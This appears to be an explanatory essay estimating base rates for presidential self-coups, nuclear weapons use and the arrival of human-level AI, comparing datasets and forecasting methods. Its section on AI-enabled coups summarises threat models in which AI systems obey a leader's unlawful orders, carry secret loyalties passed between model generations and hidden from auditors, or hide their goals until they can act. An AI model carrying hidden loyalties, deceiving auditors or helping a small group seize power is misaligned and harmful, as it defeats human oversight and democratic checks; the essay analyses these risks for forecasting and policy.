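The United States has only one disputed case, so it makes sense to look abroad. In December 2024, a few days after President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, John Chin and Joe Wright, political scientists who helped build the Colpus dataset of coups, wrote in Asia Times that they had recorded 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945, including Yoon's and Trump's. More than four in five had succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups. A third of the self-coup attempts had come in the previous decade. The data were unpublished at the time.

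Other researchers get very different totals. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, combined eight datasets with his own coding and found 147 self-coups, plus 90 candidates that did not fully meet his criteria. A broader dataset, *Incumbent takeovers*, also includes leaders who gradually dismantle the checks on their power, as Viktor Orbán did in Hungary.

| Source | Whose power grabs it covers | Period | Number |
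|---|---|---|---|
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues | All leaders | 1951–2021 | 31 |
| Illinois News Bureau, on the Cline Center's register | All leaders | Since 1945 | 40 |
| Chin and Wright | Elected leaders only | Since 1945 | 46 |
| Goldsmith | All leaders | 1950–2022 | 147 |
| *Incumbent takeovers* | All leaders, including gradual takeovers | 1918–2019 | 495 |

Chin and Wright count more self-coups by elected leaders alone than the Cline Center counts by all leaders, so the difference must come from their definitions. Goldsmith complains that scholars disagree even about where and when self-coups have happened.

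They do not agree on how often self-coups succeed, either. Pion-Berlin and colleagues started from the Cline Center's data, recoded some of it and sorted the cases by type of government. Dictators succeeded in 18 of 21 attempts. Presidents in democracies succeeded in two of seven, and prime ministers in both of theirs, which makes four of nine for democracies, against Chin and Wright's four in five. (The figures by type of government don't quite add up to the stated total of 31, but the error is too small to matter here.)

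Part of the gap probably comes from what each team counts as an attempt. Pion-Berlin and colleagues count only open clashes in which a leader uses or threatens force against a parliament or court. Chin and Wright report that only a quarter of the attempts on their list involved an emergency declaration like Yoon's, and that election interference and attacks on the opposition were much more common. A leader who jails a rival before an election may well succeed more often than one who sends troops into a parliament.

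The number of failed self-coups depends on how researchers judge cases like El Salvador's. In February 2020 President Nayib Bukele walked into the legislature with about 50 armed soldiers and police and gave its members a week to approve a loan. He backed down when the Supreme Court ruled against him, so Pion-Berlin and colleagues call it a failed self-coup. But Chin and Wright say that only one leader, Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic, stayed in office for more than a year after a failed self-coup. Bukele was still president when they wrote, so they must have either counted 2020 as a success or left it out.

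Failures are also easier to miss. If a president sounds out his generals and drops the idea when they refuse, nobody else may learn of it for decades. Between December 2022 and early 2026, the total in the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* grew from 975 coups of all kinds to 1,161. The additions comprise 31 successes, 62 failed attempts and 93 conspiracies that never became attempts. Some were recent, and others were presumably older events that researchers had missed. If self-coups follow the same pattern, their success rate is lower than four in five.

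### Which countries belong in the denominator?

The chance that a president seizes power is the chance that he tries multiplied by the chance that he succeeds if he tries. We can calculate a success rate from the 46 cases alone, but to calculate the rate of attempts we also need to count the elected leaders who did not try. Suppose the world had roughly 60 elected governments in an average year since 1945. That is about 4,800 country-years, so the rate of attempts was just under 1% a year, or 3.8% over a four-year term. The chance that a president seizes power during a term is then 3% if 80% of attempts succeed, or 1.1% if two in seven do.

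The rate looks higher for the last decade, when about fifteen of the attempts, a third of the total, took place. If there were about 100 elected governments in those years, the rate was 1.5% per government per year. Over four years, that gives a 5.9% chance of an attempt and a 4.7% chance of a successful one, again assuming that 80% of attempts succeed.

These are averages over countries as different as Haiti and Norway, and Chin and Wright largely agree with most people's first reaction that the United States doesn't belong with them. They think long-established democracies build up "democratic capital", a stock of habits and institutions that makes self-coups rare. If we take 20 countries that have been democracies for the whole 80 years, and Trump's is the only attempt among them, the rate is 1 in 1,600 country-years, or 0.25% over a four-year term. That is a fifteenth of the rate for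 all elected governments.

But it is not clear that age protects a democracy from its own leader. According to Liberal Currents' *Is It a Coup?*, the political scientist Milan Svolik found that democracies become much safer from military coups after about twenty years without one, but that the risk of a takeover by the incumbent shows no such drop. Uruguay had been a democracy for about thirty years when its president dissolved the legislature in 1973, and South Korea for 37 years when Yoon declared martial law. Whether these cases count toward the base rate depends on how old a democracy must be to enter the reference class, which no statistic can settle. An 80-year minimum excludes both countries, while a 25-year minimum includes them, along with their years without a takeover attempt.

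A success rate from one country is also hard to apply to another because leaders choose when to try. Chin and Wright remark that those who try presumably expect to win, so the 80% describes leaders who considered their own army and party and thought they would succeed. Most presidents would be less likely to succeed, which may be why they don't try.

### The people a self-coup needs

Leaders weighing their chances of seizing power mostly consider whether other people will cooperate. Launching nuclear weapons takes only a short chain of officers, but a president who wants to rule without Congress needs soldiers to hold buildings, police to make arrests, officials to keep paying salaries and a public that keeps going to work. Pion-Berlin and colleagues think the soldiers matter most. In Peru in 1992, the army surrounded the congress with tanks, and President Alberto Fujimori's self-coup succeeded.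 The armed forces also backed the successful self-coups in Pakistan and Uruguay. In Indonesia, Ecuador and Gambia, the armed forces refused, and the president fell. Of the failed self-coups, only Bukele's had military support.

Nine cases can't prove much, and causation may run both ways, since generals tend to back whoever seems likely to win. Chin and Wright more cautiously call military support helpful but not always decisive. They find that most attempts fail when military and party elites desert the leader, sometimes because crowds in the streets make them nervous. Either way, the attempt fails because people the leader was counting on refuse to go along.

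In South Korea, President Yoon declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m., the National Assembly voted to demand its repeal just after 1 a.m., and Yoon announced at about 4:30 a.m. that he would lift it, according to *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration*. All 190 members present voted against him, including 18 from his own party. But as OPB's *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2025) explains, the legislature can demand that a president cancel martial law but has no veto over it. The vote would have had little effect if soldiers had cleared the chamber first. Troops went to the building, but the military balked at using force. The political scientist Kang Won-taek told OPB that this was partly because of May 1980, when the military government crushed an uprising in Gwangju.

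Six days after the Capitol riot, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told all service members in a memorandum that any act to disrupt the constitutional process was against the law and that Biden would be inaugurated. Pion-Berlin and colleagues reprint the memorandum.

No president has seized power in 237 years because each would have needed the cooperation of many people, and presidents knew that many of them would refuse.

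### Replacing the people who could refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this need. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design, and that can run robots good enough to replace soldiers. In April 2025 they wrote that such AI was far beyond existing systems, but that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years.

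A president's simplest route to seizing power is to give the orders openly. A military that buys autonomous weapons has to decide whose orders they follow, and the president, as commander in chief, has a respectable reason to ask that they follow his. Forethought imagines a system trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on what to do when the two conflict. Even if nobody planned a coup when the system was designed, a later president could use it to carry out orders that human soldiers would have refused. Similarly, a president who replaces civil servants with obedient software no longer has to fear that they will stall, resign or talk to the press.

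AI could also have secret loyalties. In this scenario, the head of an AI company tells its AI systems, which by then do most of the company's research, to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes this loyalty on to the next, and eventually the military buys one of these systems. Auditors may not detect the loyalty if their tools are weaker than the company's. Forethought points to experiments in which researchers trained models to hide their goals until they had a chance to act on them, but concedes that such deception was still basic and easy to detect in April 2025.

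A few people could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to hack the military's machines, build weapons in secret, or plan a slow campaign against courts and elections. None of them would need to be president. There are no past cases of a company executive with a robot army, and the record of the 45 presidents has no bearing on such a case.

The odds depend heavily on how many people a president needs. Suppose ten groups must cooperate, such as army commanders, the capital's police and the Treasury's payments staff, and each has a 50% chance of complying, independently of the others. The chance that all ten comply is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Now suppose that AI replaces eight of them and does whatever the president says. The chance rises to 25% because only two groups can still refuse, even though they are no more willing to comply than before and the president is no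 more popular.

The example exaggerates the effect because real groups watch one another. Suppose that half the time the mood favors the president and each group has a 90% chance of complying, and half the time the mood is against him and each has a 10% chance. Each group's overall chance of complying is still one half. But ten groups would now all comply 17% of the time, and two groups would both comply 41% of the time, so cutting the number from ten to two multiplies the risk by about 2.4 instead of 256. Coups seem to work somewhat like this. Forethought notes that they often succeed by making success look inevitable, which discourages resistance.

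A leader also doesn't need everyone. If any six of the ten would be enough, the chance is already 38% without AI. Forethought points out that a few battalions have carried out successful coups where they could keep the other forces from intervening. It concludes, correctly, that AI need replace only part of an army to be dangerous. But these coups also mean that human armies protect us less than the 0.1% figure suggests.

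The example also assumes that the AI obeys. If one system replaces the eight groups, it would have to refuse 255 times out of 256 to bring the chance back down to 0.1%. That standard is demanding but not absurd, and a system that met it in every setting would refuse more reliably than most colonels. Four systems from independent developers would also bring the chance down to 0.1% if each refused only three times out of four. This is a good argument for Forethought's recommendation that militaries buy AI from several suppliers. The argument fails if the systems share a flaw, which Forethought thinks is likely if one company's AI designs most of them.

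### Courts, rival developers and slow armies

Forethought expects legislators, judges and generals to oppose an army that obeys one man and to press for military AI systems that follow the law. It recommends such systems too, but doubts that they will be enough. Laws are often least clear in a constitutional crisis, when each side claims to be acting legally, and a president with good AI lawyers could produce a justification for almost any order. In a war scare, a government might also deploy the systems before settling the rules for them.

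Courts can stop a leader even when he has the army's support, as El Salvador's judges stopped President Nayib Bukele in 2020. But his party won a large majority the following year, and the new legislature dismissed the judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber on its first day. Judges depend on other people to carry out their rulings, so a president who no longer needs those people has less reason to fear the courts.

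Competition between AI developers protects against some of these dangers better than others. If several companies have equally good systems, none of them can easily hack everyone else or get a hidden loyalty past rival auditors. Forethought replies that the field may narrow because the largest training runs will soon cost more than a billion dollars, a company that automates its own research could pull far ahead, and a government might merge the leading projects for security. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led on one hard science benchmark, and all three were still competing in October 2026. But competition does little to stop AI systems from openly obeying a president, because competing suppliers could all sell him AI soldiers that follow his orders.

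Slow military adoption seems the most serious difficulty for anyone forecasting the next few years. Militaries take a long time to buy things, and generals have their own reasons not to hand over their commands. Forethought answers that competition with foreign powers will force the pace, particularly once AI speeds up weapons research, and that a secret build-up of robots would not need the military to adopt anything. The first answer is plausible but gives no date. The second assumes that someone could design and manufacture an army without suppliers, neighbors or tax authorities noticing, which is a much stronger assumption than rapid military adoption.

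No leader has yet seized power with machines in place of soldiers, so recent events can test only parts of the argument. The South Korean case suggests that the old mechanism still worked in December 2024, even in a country with a very modern army. In the United States, Liberal Currents reported in early 2025 that people working for Elon Musk, then an adviser to Trump, had tried to close the country's foreign aid agency and created a "back door" into the Treasury. This did not depend on advanced AI, and a federal judge temporarily restricted their access to the payment systems. But if the report is right, it illustrates one step of the argument, that a small team with access to the computers could try to do what once needed the cooperation of many officials.

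A forecaster who takes the argument seriously can still use the historical rate, but only for years in which presidents depend on soldiers and officials. Suppose the chance of a successful seizure is 1% a term then, and 10% once AI has replaced enough of them. If there is a one-in-ten chance that this happens early in the next term, the overall risk for that term is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. If the chance of replacement rises to one in two for a later term, the risk is 5.5%. These inputs are invented, and the record of presidents supports only the 1%. The 10% depends on how governments deploy the technology, and Forethought hopes to lower it with a rule that no single person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

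## Eighty years of presidents with nuclear weapons

A president needs far fewer people to launch nuclear weapons than to seize power. The Congressional Research Service explains that the president has sole authority to order their use. He may ask for advice, but he doesn't need Congress or his generals to agree, and they can't overrule him. To order a strike, he proves his identity with codes on a card he always carries and chooses a plan, which the armed forces then execute. Officers must obey only legal orders, but doubts about an order's legality would probably lead to a conversation and a modified order rather than a refusal.

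The system dates from the Cold War and was built for speed. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and some analysts think this leaves the president less than ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate. He can also use nuclear weapons before anyone has attacked, and the only legal limit on this is the laws of war. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) traces his authority to statutes as well as to his constitutional role as commander in chief, so Congress could probably narrow it.

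When Harry Truman approved the atomic bombing of Japan in 1945, nobody could have worked out a base rate for the use of nuclear weapons. There is now a record of fourteen presidents who have had the bomb, and only Truman used it.

### What 81 quiet years support

If we count only the presidents after Truman, the rule of succession gives the next person to take office a 1/15 (6.7%) chance of using nuclear weapons. Including Truman raises that to 2/16 (12.5%). But Gerald Ford served for two and a half years and Ronald Reagan for eight, so years are a better unit. After 81 years without use in war, the same rule gives a 1/83 (1.2%) chance of use in the next year, and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.5/82 (0.6%). Over a four-year term, those chances come to 4.7% and 2.4%.

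No other country has used nuclear weapons in war either, so the same calculation gives 1.2% for use by anyone. Both estimates can be right only if all the risk comes from the United States. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and they have had them for a combined total of roughly 520 years. Treating each of those years as a trial gives a chance of 1/522, or 0.19%, per country per year, and about 1.7% per year for all nine together. This method changes the estimate for the world little but cuts the one for the US president to about a sixth.

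All these annual figures leave out 1945. Counting it as a year of nuclear use gives 2/84, or 2.4%, twice the usual estimate. There are good reasons to exclude it, since the United States was fighting a world war and no enemy could retaliate with nuclear weapons. But a forecaster who excludes it has already decided that one year was not exchangeable with the others.

Another way to read a string of zeros is to ask how high the risk could have been without our noticing. Suppose the chance of use is *p* in every year, independently. The chance of *n* quiet years in a row is (1 − p)^n, and we look for the *p* that makes this only 5%:

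(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who have done more than 30 operations without a particular disaster. For 81 years, the rule gives 3.7% per year. If the risk were constant and higher than that, there would have been less than a 5% chance of going 81 years without the event.

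It is a mistake to treat that upper bound as a cautious estimate, as people sometimes do. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show why in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, using the case of Smith's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 3/13,000. Overestimating that rate means underestimating her chance of having the disorder, which is 1.8% using the upper bound and 5.3% using the paper's best estimate of the rate.

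The same thing can happen with a missile warning. A president who has exaggerated the chance of an attack, to be on the safe side, is more likely to believe a false alarm. Winkler and colleagues prefer that people choose the prior using everything they know. They point out that the uniform and Jeffreys priors both put half their weight on probabilities above 50%, and few people in 1945 could have believed that nuclear use was more likely than not every year.

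### Were the years alike?

Thomas Schelling's Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), gives the best reason to doubt that the years were independent. Schelling, an economist, thinks that non-use became a tradition, and that each year without nuclear use made the next one safer. In 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wanted to get rid of the "taboo" on nuclear weapons, and two years later President Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use them on military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". By 1964 President Johnson was talking about "19 peril-filled years" without nuclear use as something valuable that a president would have to give up to use the weapons. If Schelling is right, 1.2% is an average of riskier early years and safer recent ones, and overstates the current risk.

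The tradition could also break. Schelling says we do not know whether it would have recovered if Truman had used the bomb in Korea. People might have been horrified again, or concluded that small nuclear weapons work. After one use, the rule of succession's estimate would rise only from 1/83 to 2/84, which seems far too small a change if the first use makes the second much easier.

Schelling's lecture also suggests counting each occasion when a nuclear power might have felt tempted to use its weapons as a trial. He mentions at least eight between 1950 and the 1980s: two in Korea, then Dien Bien Phu, the Taiwan Strait, Vietnam, the Suez canal in 1973, Afghanistan and the Falklands. Zero uses in eight occasions gives a probability of 1/10 for the next one. That is compatible with about 1% a year, because these occasions come once or twice a decade, but it implies that the risk is much higher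 when a nuclear power is losing a war and much lower when none is.

The weapons changed too. In 1945 bombers took hours to reach their targets, so a president did not face a ten-minute decision. Arsenals then grew enormously, though Anthony Barrett notes in *False Alarms, True Dangers?* that the American and Russian ones have since shrunk. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that the Defense Department is now replacing many parts of the command network, which by some counts has 250 separate systems. Over the next few years, the network will therefore rely partly on equipment with no track record.

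A forecaster might respond by excluding the Cold War as too different from the present. The record then begins at the end of 1991 and contains 35 years without an event, so the estimate is 1/37, or 2.7%. Leaving out the most dangerous decades more than doubles the estimated risk, because a shorter run of zeros gives the prior more influence. This shows how little information about nuclear weapons the formula uses.

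### Near misses

Martin Hellman compares each year to a coin toss that has so far always landed on tails. A record of the results alone leaves out the near misses, when the coin teetered on its edge before falling. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, he borrows a method from engineering that also uses near misses, and he illustrates it with Concorde. The supersonic airliner had no fatal crashes until July 2000, but its tires failed ten to a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures punctured a fuel tank. In the crash, a tire burst, the tank leaked, the fuel caught fire and the plane came down. The first two steps had happened repeatedly before, and an analyst could have estimated the probability of the other two from fires on other aircraft.

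In October 1962, after the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, the risk of nuclear war rose sharply. American destroyers attacked Soviet submarines without knowing that they carried nuclear torpedoes. One submarine captain reportedly gave orders to arm his, but another officer talked him out of it. Hellman thinks a 25% chance that the captain would have used it is not unreasonable. He also suggests that the worst month of the crisis probably contained more than 10% of all the risk since 1955, which would mean that the risk was spread very unevenly over the years.

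The other famous case is from 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellite data indicated five incoming American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he had no hard evidence and broke procedure by saying so. Sunlight had triggered the sensors. Neither case depended on a decision by the American president, so presidential restraint explains only part of why there has been no nuclear war.

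In *What Are the Odds?*, Carl Lundgren (2013) uses such incidents to estimate the probability of nuclear war. For Cuba, he starts with the estimates of two insiders. President Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and one in two, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at 1%. The peaceful outcome does little to settle that disagreement. Someone who trusted both men equally beforehand should still think afterwards that there is a 37% chance Kennedy was right.

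Lundgren takes the midpoint, about 21%, as his prior. He assumes that war would first have required a major provocation, such as an American invasion of Cuba, and that such a provocation would have led to nuclear war half the time. No such provocation happened, so his estimate for the crisis falls to 11.5%. He then guesses that all the other crises of the Cold War together were as dangerous as a second Cuban missile crisis, which gives 14.3% for the whole period.

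Accidents and false alarms need more steps:

- **Weights.** A mishap during a crisis counts as one unit of risk and a mishap at a quiet time as half a unit. A warning that leaves leaders only minutes to respond counts as five. The total is about 100 units.
- **Mistakes.** Lundgren finds one occasion on which the system mistook a mishap for an attack, which is the 1983 alarm. After he adds a prior worth half a mistake in five units, the chance of a mistake is 1.5/105, or 1.4% per unit.
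- **Escalation.** He estimates how often a mistake would lead to war, with figures from 10% for a mishap at a quiet time to about 76% for the worst false alarms.

This gives a 34.9% chance of war by mishap during the Cold War. Including the crises raises the chance of war to 44.3%, or 1.3% a year.

Lundgren's estimate is almost the same as the one from the rule of succession, but this is mostly luck, because his result depends heavily on how he treats the Soviet false alarm of 1983. He counts it as a mistake by the Soviet system, even though Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the alarm to be false. Someone could reasonably say that Petrov was part of the system and that it worked. If the incident had never happened, the mishap risk would be 14.6%, and the combined figure would fall to roughly 27%, or 0.7% a year.

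Most near misses are ambiguous in this way. They show that the world gets into dangerous situations more often than a count of wars suggests, but also that something has stopped every one of them. *Less Hollywood More Car Crash*, from the Cambridge research centre CRASSH, concludes both that cool heads tend to prevail and that there have been too many incidents for comfort. Vice reports that there were 43 to 255 false alarms a year between 1977 and 1983. At least 300 alarms in seven years without a launch is good evidence that the filters catch routine errors, but much weaker evidence that they would catch a false alarm in the middle of a crisis.

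The list of near misses is also incomplete and still growing. The story of the submarine captain came out only in 2002, so an analyst working in 1990 would have known the correct number of nuclear wars but undercounted the close calls.

### How far the estimates disagree

| Source | What the estimate covers | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of succession | Any use in war | 1.2% |
| Jeffreys prior | Any use in war | 0.6% |
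| Hellman in 2008, as given by CRASSH | War from a crisis like Cuba | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Hellman, later chapter | Failure of nuclear deterrence | About 1% |
| Lundgren | War from a crisis or mishap, Cold War only | 1.3% |

Several of these estimates are close to 1%, which makes the field look more settled than it is. The appendix by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) accompanies a model of war between the United States and Russia that begins by mistake, which combines the rates of crises and false alarms with the chance that a leader would respond by launching. The model's median is about 0.9% a year, but its 90% range runs from 0.02% to 7%. Over the 85-year life of a child born today, a constant risk of 0.02% a year adds up to less than 2%, which might be tolerable, but 1% a year adds up to an intolerable 57%.

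The last steps before a nuclear war are the hardest to estimate, because nobody has observed them. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets out 14 scenarios and collects 60 historical incidents, but in none of them did a leader launch in response to a false alarm. The missing numbers have to come from judgment. Spencer Graves uses a similar method, and when someone called it rank speculation, he answered that refusing to speculate amounts in practice to treating the risk as negligible. That is a good reason to make an estimate, but not to treat it as precise.

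Forecasters who watched one crisis closely did not agree either. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which discusses wars that might delay AI, lists forecasts from the autumn of 2022, when people feared that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. In October the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance within twelve months at 16%. In November another group, Good Judgment, put it at 5%. Russia did not use one, as both groups expected. Both figures are far above 1.2%, but they lie on either side of the 10% from Schelling's eight occasions. Those occasions seem the more suitable reference class for a nuclear power in a war that is going badly.

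### Two forecasts from a short record

Schelling recalls that in 1960, when the record was fifteen years long, C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had been a scientist and a civil servant, said on the front page of The New York Times that nuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals. That phrase does not appear in the text of Snow's address, *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, where he says, "Within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off." He calls this a certainty, but only if the arms race speeds up, other countries join in and there is no agreement to stop nuclear tests.

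No nuclear weapon exploded in war or by accident in the next ten years, but it isn't obvious that Snow's condition held. He got some of what he wanted in 1963, when a treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. But a good deal of what he feared also happened: testing continued underground, the superpowers' arsenals kept growing, and China built a bomb.

Snow argued that if enough states make enough weapons, some will go off "through accident, or folly, or madness". Over an unlimited time this is nearly right, since small risks add up. But the argument gives no rate, and Snow needed a very high one. A 95% chance of an explosion within ten years requires a risk of 26% a year, and at that rate the chance of no explosion in the fifteen years that had already passed was only 1%. The rule of succession would have given him 38% for the decade. Snow could reply that the early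 record came from a world with fewer bombs and fewer countries that had them, but this would justify a higher estimate without justifying certainty.

Luck may still have played a part. In January 1961, a few weeks after Snow spoke, an American bomber carrying nuclear weapons broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and a government report later found that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a major catastrophe. Even if the risk of a nuclear catastrophe had been 5% a year, the world would have had a 60% chance of going a decade without one. Snow's reasoning was bad whether the risk in the 1960s was high or low.

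Kennedy gave his warning on 21 March 1963, when he was asked whether he still hoped for a test ban. He said he was "haunted by the feeling that by 1970, unless we are successful," there might be 10 nuclear powers instead of 4, and by 1975, 15 or 20 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He added that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had the weapons. People often leave out the condition "unless we are successful". Robert Gard (2012), in *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, replaces it with an ellipsis.

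By 1975 there were seven nuclear powers, counting Israel, which has never admitted to having the bomb, and India, which had tested a device the year before. A simple base rate would have given six or seven, because four countries had built the bomb in the eighteen years before Kennedy spoke, and the same pace would have added two or three more over the next twelve. But this method is easy to choose in hindsight, and Kennedy had a reason to expect the pace to quicken, since Snow had estimated that a dozen or more states could build nuclear weapons within about six years.

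Most of the states that could build a bomb chose not to, partly because of policy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, American alliances reduced many countries' need for their own weapons, and South Korea and Taiwan stopped work on a bomb under pressure from Washington. A forecast qualified with "unless we are successful" hasn't failed if the people who heard it then succeeded, at least in part.

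Luck is a weaker explanation for the failure of Kennedy's forecast than for Snow's. Dozens of governments had to decide, over many years, whether to build nuclear weapons. Their decisions influenced one another, but it would still be surprising if so many had held back by chance. Snow's forecast concerned a single outcome for the whole world, and ten years were quite likely to pass without the disaster he predicted even if the danger was serious.

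## When will human-level AI arrive?

Nobody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), so its track record consists only of failed attempts. Forecasters who count the years since 1945 without a nuclear attack at least know that nuclear weapons work. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) asks how much forecasters can learn from AGI's record. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

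Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Once a year this person learns how many researchers work on AI, how much computing power they use, and that AGI still doesn't exist. The person hears nothing about what AI systems can do. What probability should this person have given in 2021 to AGI arriving by the end of 2036, knowing that nobody had built it by the end of 2020?

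### Sixty-four failures

The simplest approach treats each year as a trial. By 2020, 64 trials had failed, so the rule of succession gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next one. The chance that the next 16 all fail is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

which leaves a chance of 1 − 65/81, or about 20%, that AGI arrives by 2036.

Davidson thinks this is too high, because the rule starts from a 50% chance before any trials. It would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of building AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research hardly ever succeeds that fast, and people knew this in 1956. The failures since then have lowered the estimate a lot, but not enough to make up for the high starting point.

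The choice of a year as the trial is also arbitrary. With two-year trials, the chance of success in the first decade would have been 83%, and with monthly trials 99%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the report, warns that daily trials could lead to fairly different conclusions. Trial length does matter for forecasts made in 1956, but it hardly changes the forecast for 2036. With 768 failed months behind us and 192 to come, monthly trials give a probability of 1 − 769/961, which is again 20%. After a long run of failures, the rule's forecast depends almost entirely on the ratio of the time ahead to the time already spent.

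### A lower starting point

Davidson keeps the structure of the rule but lets the forecaster choose where it starts. The first-trial probability, *f*, is the chance of success on the first trial. The number of virtual successes, *v*, controls how fast failures lower that chance. After *n* failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

v / (v/f + n).

The forecaster in effect starts with v/f imaginary trials, v of them successes, and each real failure adds one trial to the total. When f = 1/2, setting v = 1 gives Laplace's rule and setting v = 1/2 gives the Jeffreys version.

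Davidson's preferred values are f = 1/300 and v = 1. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/364. The chance of 16 more failures in a row is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1 − 363/379, or about 4%.

The failures lower the estimate surprisingly little. Ignoring them and using 1/300 for every year would give 5.2%, while taking all 64 into account gives 4.2%. Someone who expects a project to take centuries learns little from its first few decades. The estimate depends much more on *f*, as the table shows with v = 1 throughout.

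| First-trial probability | AGI within the first 100 years of effort | AGI by 2036, given none by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 9.1% | 1.5% |
| 1/3000 | 3.2% | 0.5% |

Under this rule, researchers' long lack of success in building AGI is a reason to doubt very confident forecasts of its arrival, since no value of *f* gives more than 20%. It can't justify a forecast as low as 1%, though people often cite it to argue that AGI must be far off. A forecast that low requires having believed, before the field began, that AGI would probably take many centuries.

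### Where 1 in 300 comes from

Davidson sets *f* by comparing AGI with four reference classes, and he calls all of the resulting arguments fairly weak.

Davidson gives most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years. Taken at face value, that implies an even chance within 75 years, an *f* of 1/76 and about a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. But the list contains only successes, so he lowers *f* to 1/300 in his conservative estimate, which gives a 25% chance within a century. This adjustment more than halves the forecast, though nobody has counted the failures. His optimistic estimate is 1/50 and his lower bound is 1/3000.

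Technologies that transformed work and society are another possible class. Davidson assumes there have been two in history and spreads them over time in proportion to technological progress, which gives an upper bound of 1/130. Two cases are very few, and he admits there may have been none with an impact comparable to AGI's.

The reference class with the best data is notable mathematical conjectures. AI Impacts, a research group, found that an open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. Davidson considers this class the least informative because proving a theorem doesn't much resemble building AGI.

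The remaining class is used to limit how high *f* can be. If scientific fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020, a high *f* for all of them would imply that several should arrive every decade. Davidson expects such a list to produce fewer than 0.5 technologies per decade, so he caps *f* at 1/100, or at 1/300 on stricter assumptions.

He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 and picks 1/300, adding that a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more in either direction. As in the publisher's case, the closest comparison has the worst data. A publisher can look up more sales figures, but to get a better count of failed research programs, someone would have to decide which programs were serious and when they failed.

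### When the count starts

The regime start-time is the date before which failure is almost no evidence about later chances. Davidson mostly uses 1956. When *f* is 1/300, starting in 1945, with the first digital computers, barely changes the forecast, and starting in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, raises it from 4.2% to 4.8%.

Davidson weights years by how much technical progress they contained, because a year in the Bronze Age brought far less than a year in the 1960s. Someone could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, and counting every year since then as a full trial cuts the forecast to 0.2%. With the weights, the seven millennia before 1956 amount to only 139 modern years, and the forecast is 3.1%.

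The number of virtual successes matters even less. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 lowers the forecast to 3.6%.

### Counting researchers and computing power

The definition of a trial has a larger effect. A year in which tens of thousands of people work on AI should count for more than a year in which ten do, so Davidson also defines a trial as a 1% increase in all the research done so far. He uses percentages because ideas tend to get harder to find as a field advances, so each extra year of one person's work adds less than the last.

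To set *f* for these trials, he supposes that the calendar-year forecast is right for a field growing at an ordinary pace. He takes 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers since 1930. AI research has been growing at about 11% a year, judging by the number of published papers. Growth of 11% contains as many 1% steps as about two and a half years of growth at 4.3%, so the 64 years to 2020 count as 159 ordinary years, and the 80 years to 2036 count as 198. The calculation becomes

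1 − (299 + 159)/(299 + 198) ≈ 8%.

Faster growth means more failed trials in the past as well as more trials in the future. The forecast still roughly doubles, because there are two and a half times as many future trials and, with *f* as low as 1/300, the extra failures hardly reduce the chance of success per trial.

For computing power, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Davidson converts between research and computing using an OpenAI study of image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same performance by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings. Cumulative research roughly doubled in that time, so he treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing. The forecast is then 7% if the most expensive training run before 2036 costs $100 million, and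 13% if it costs $100 billion.

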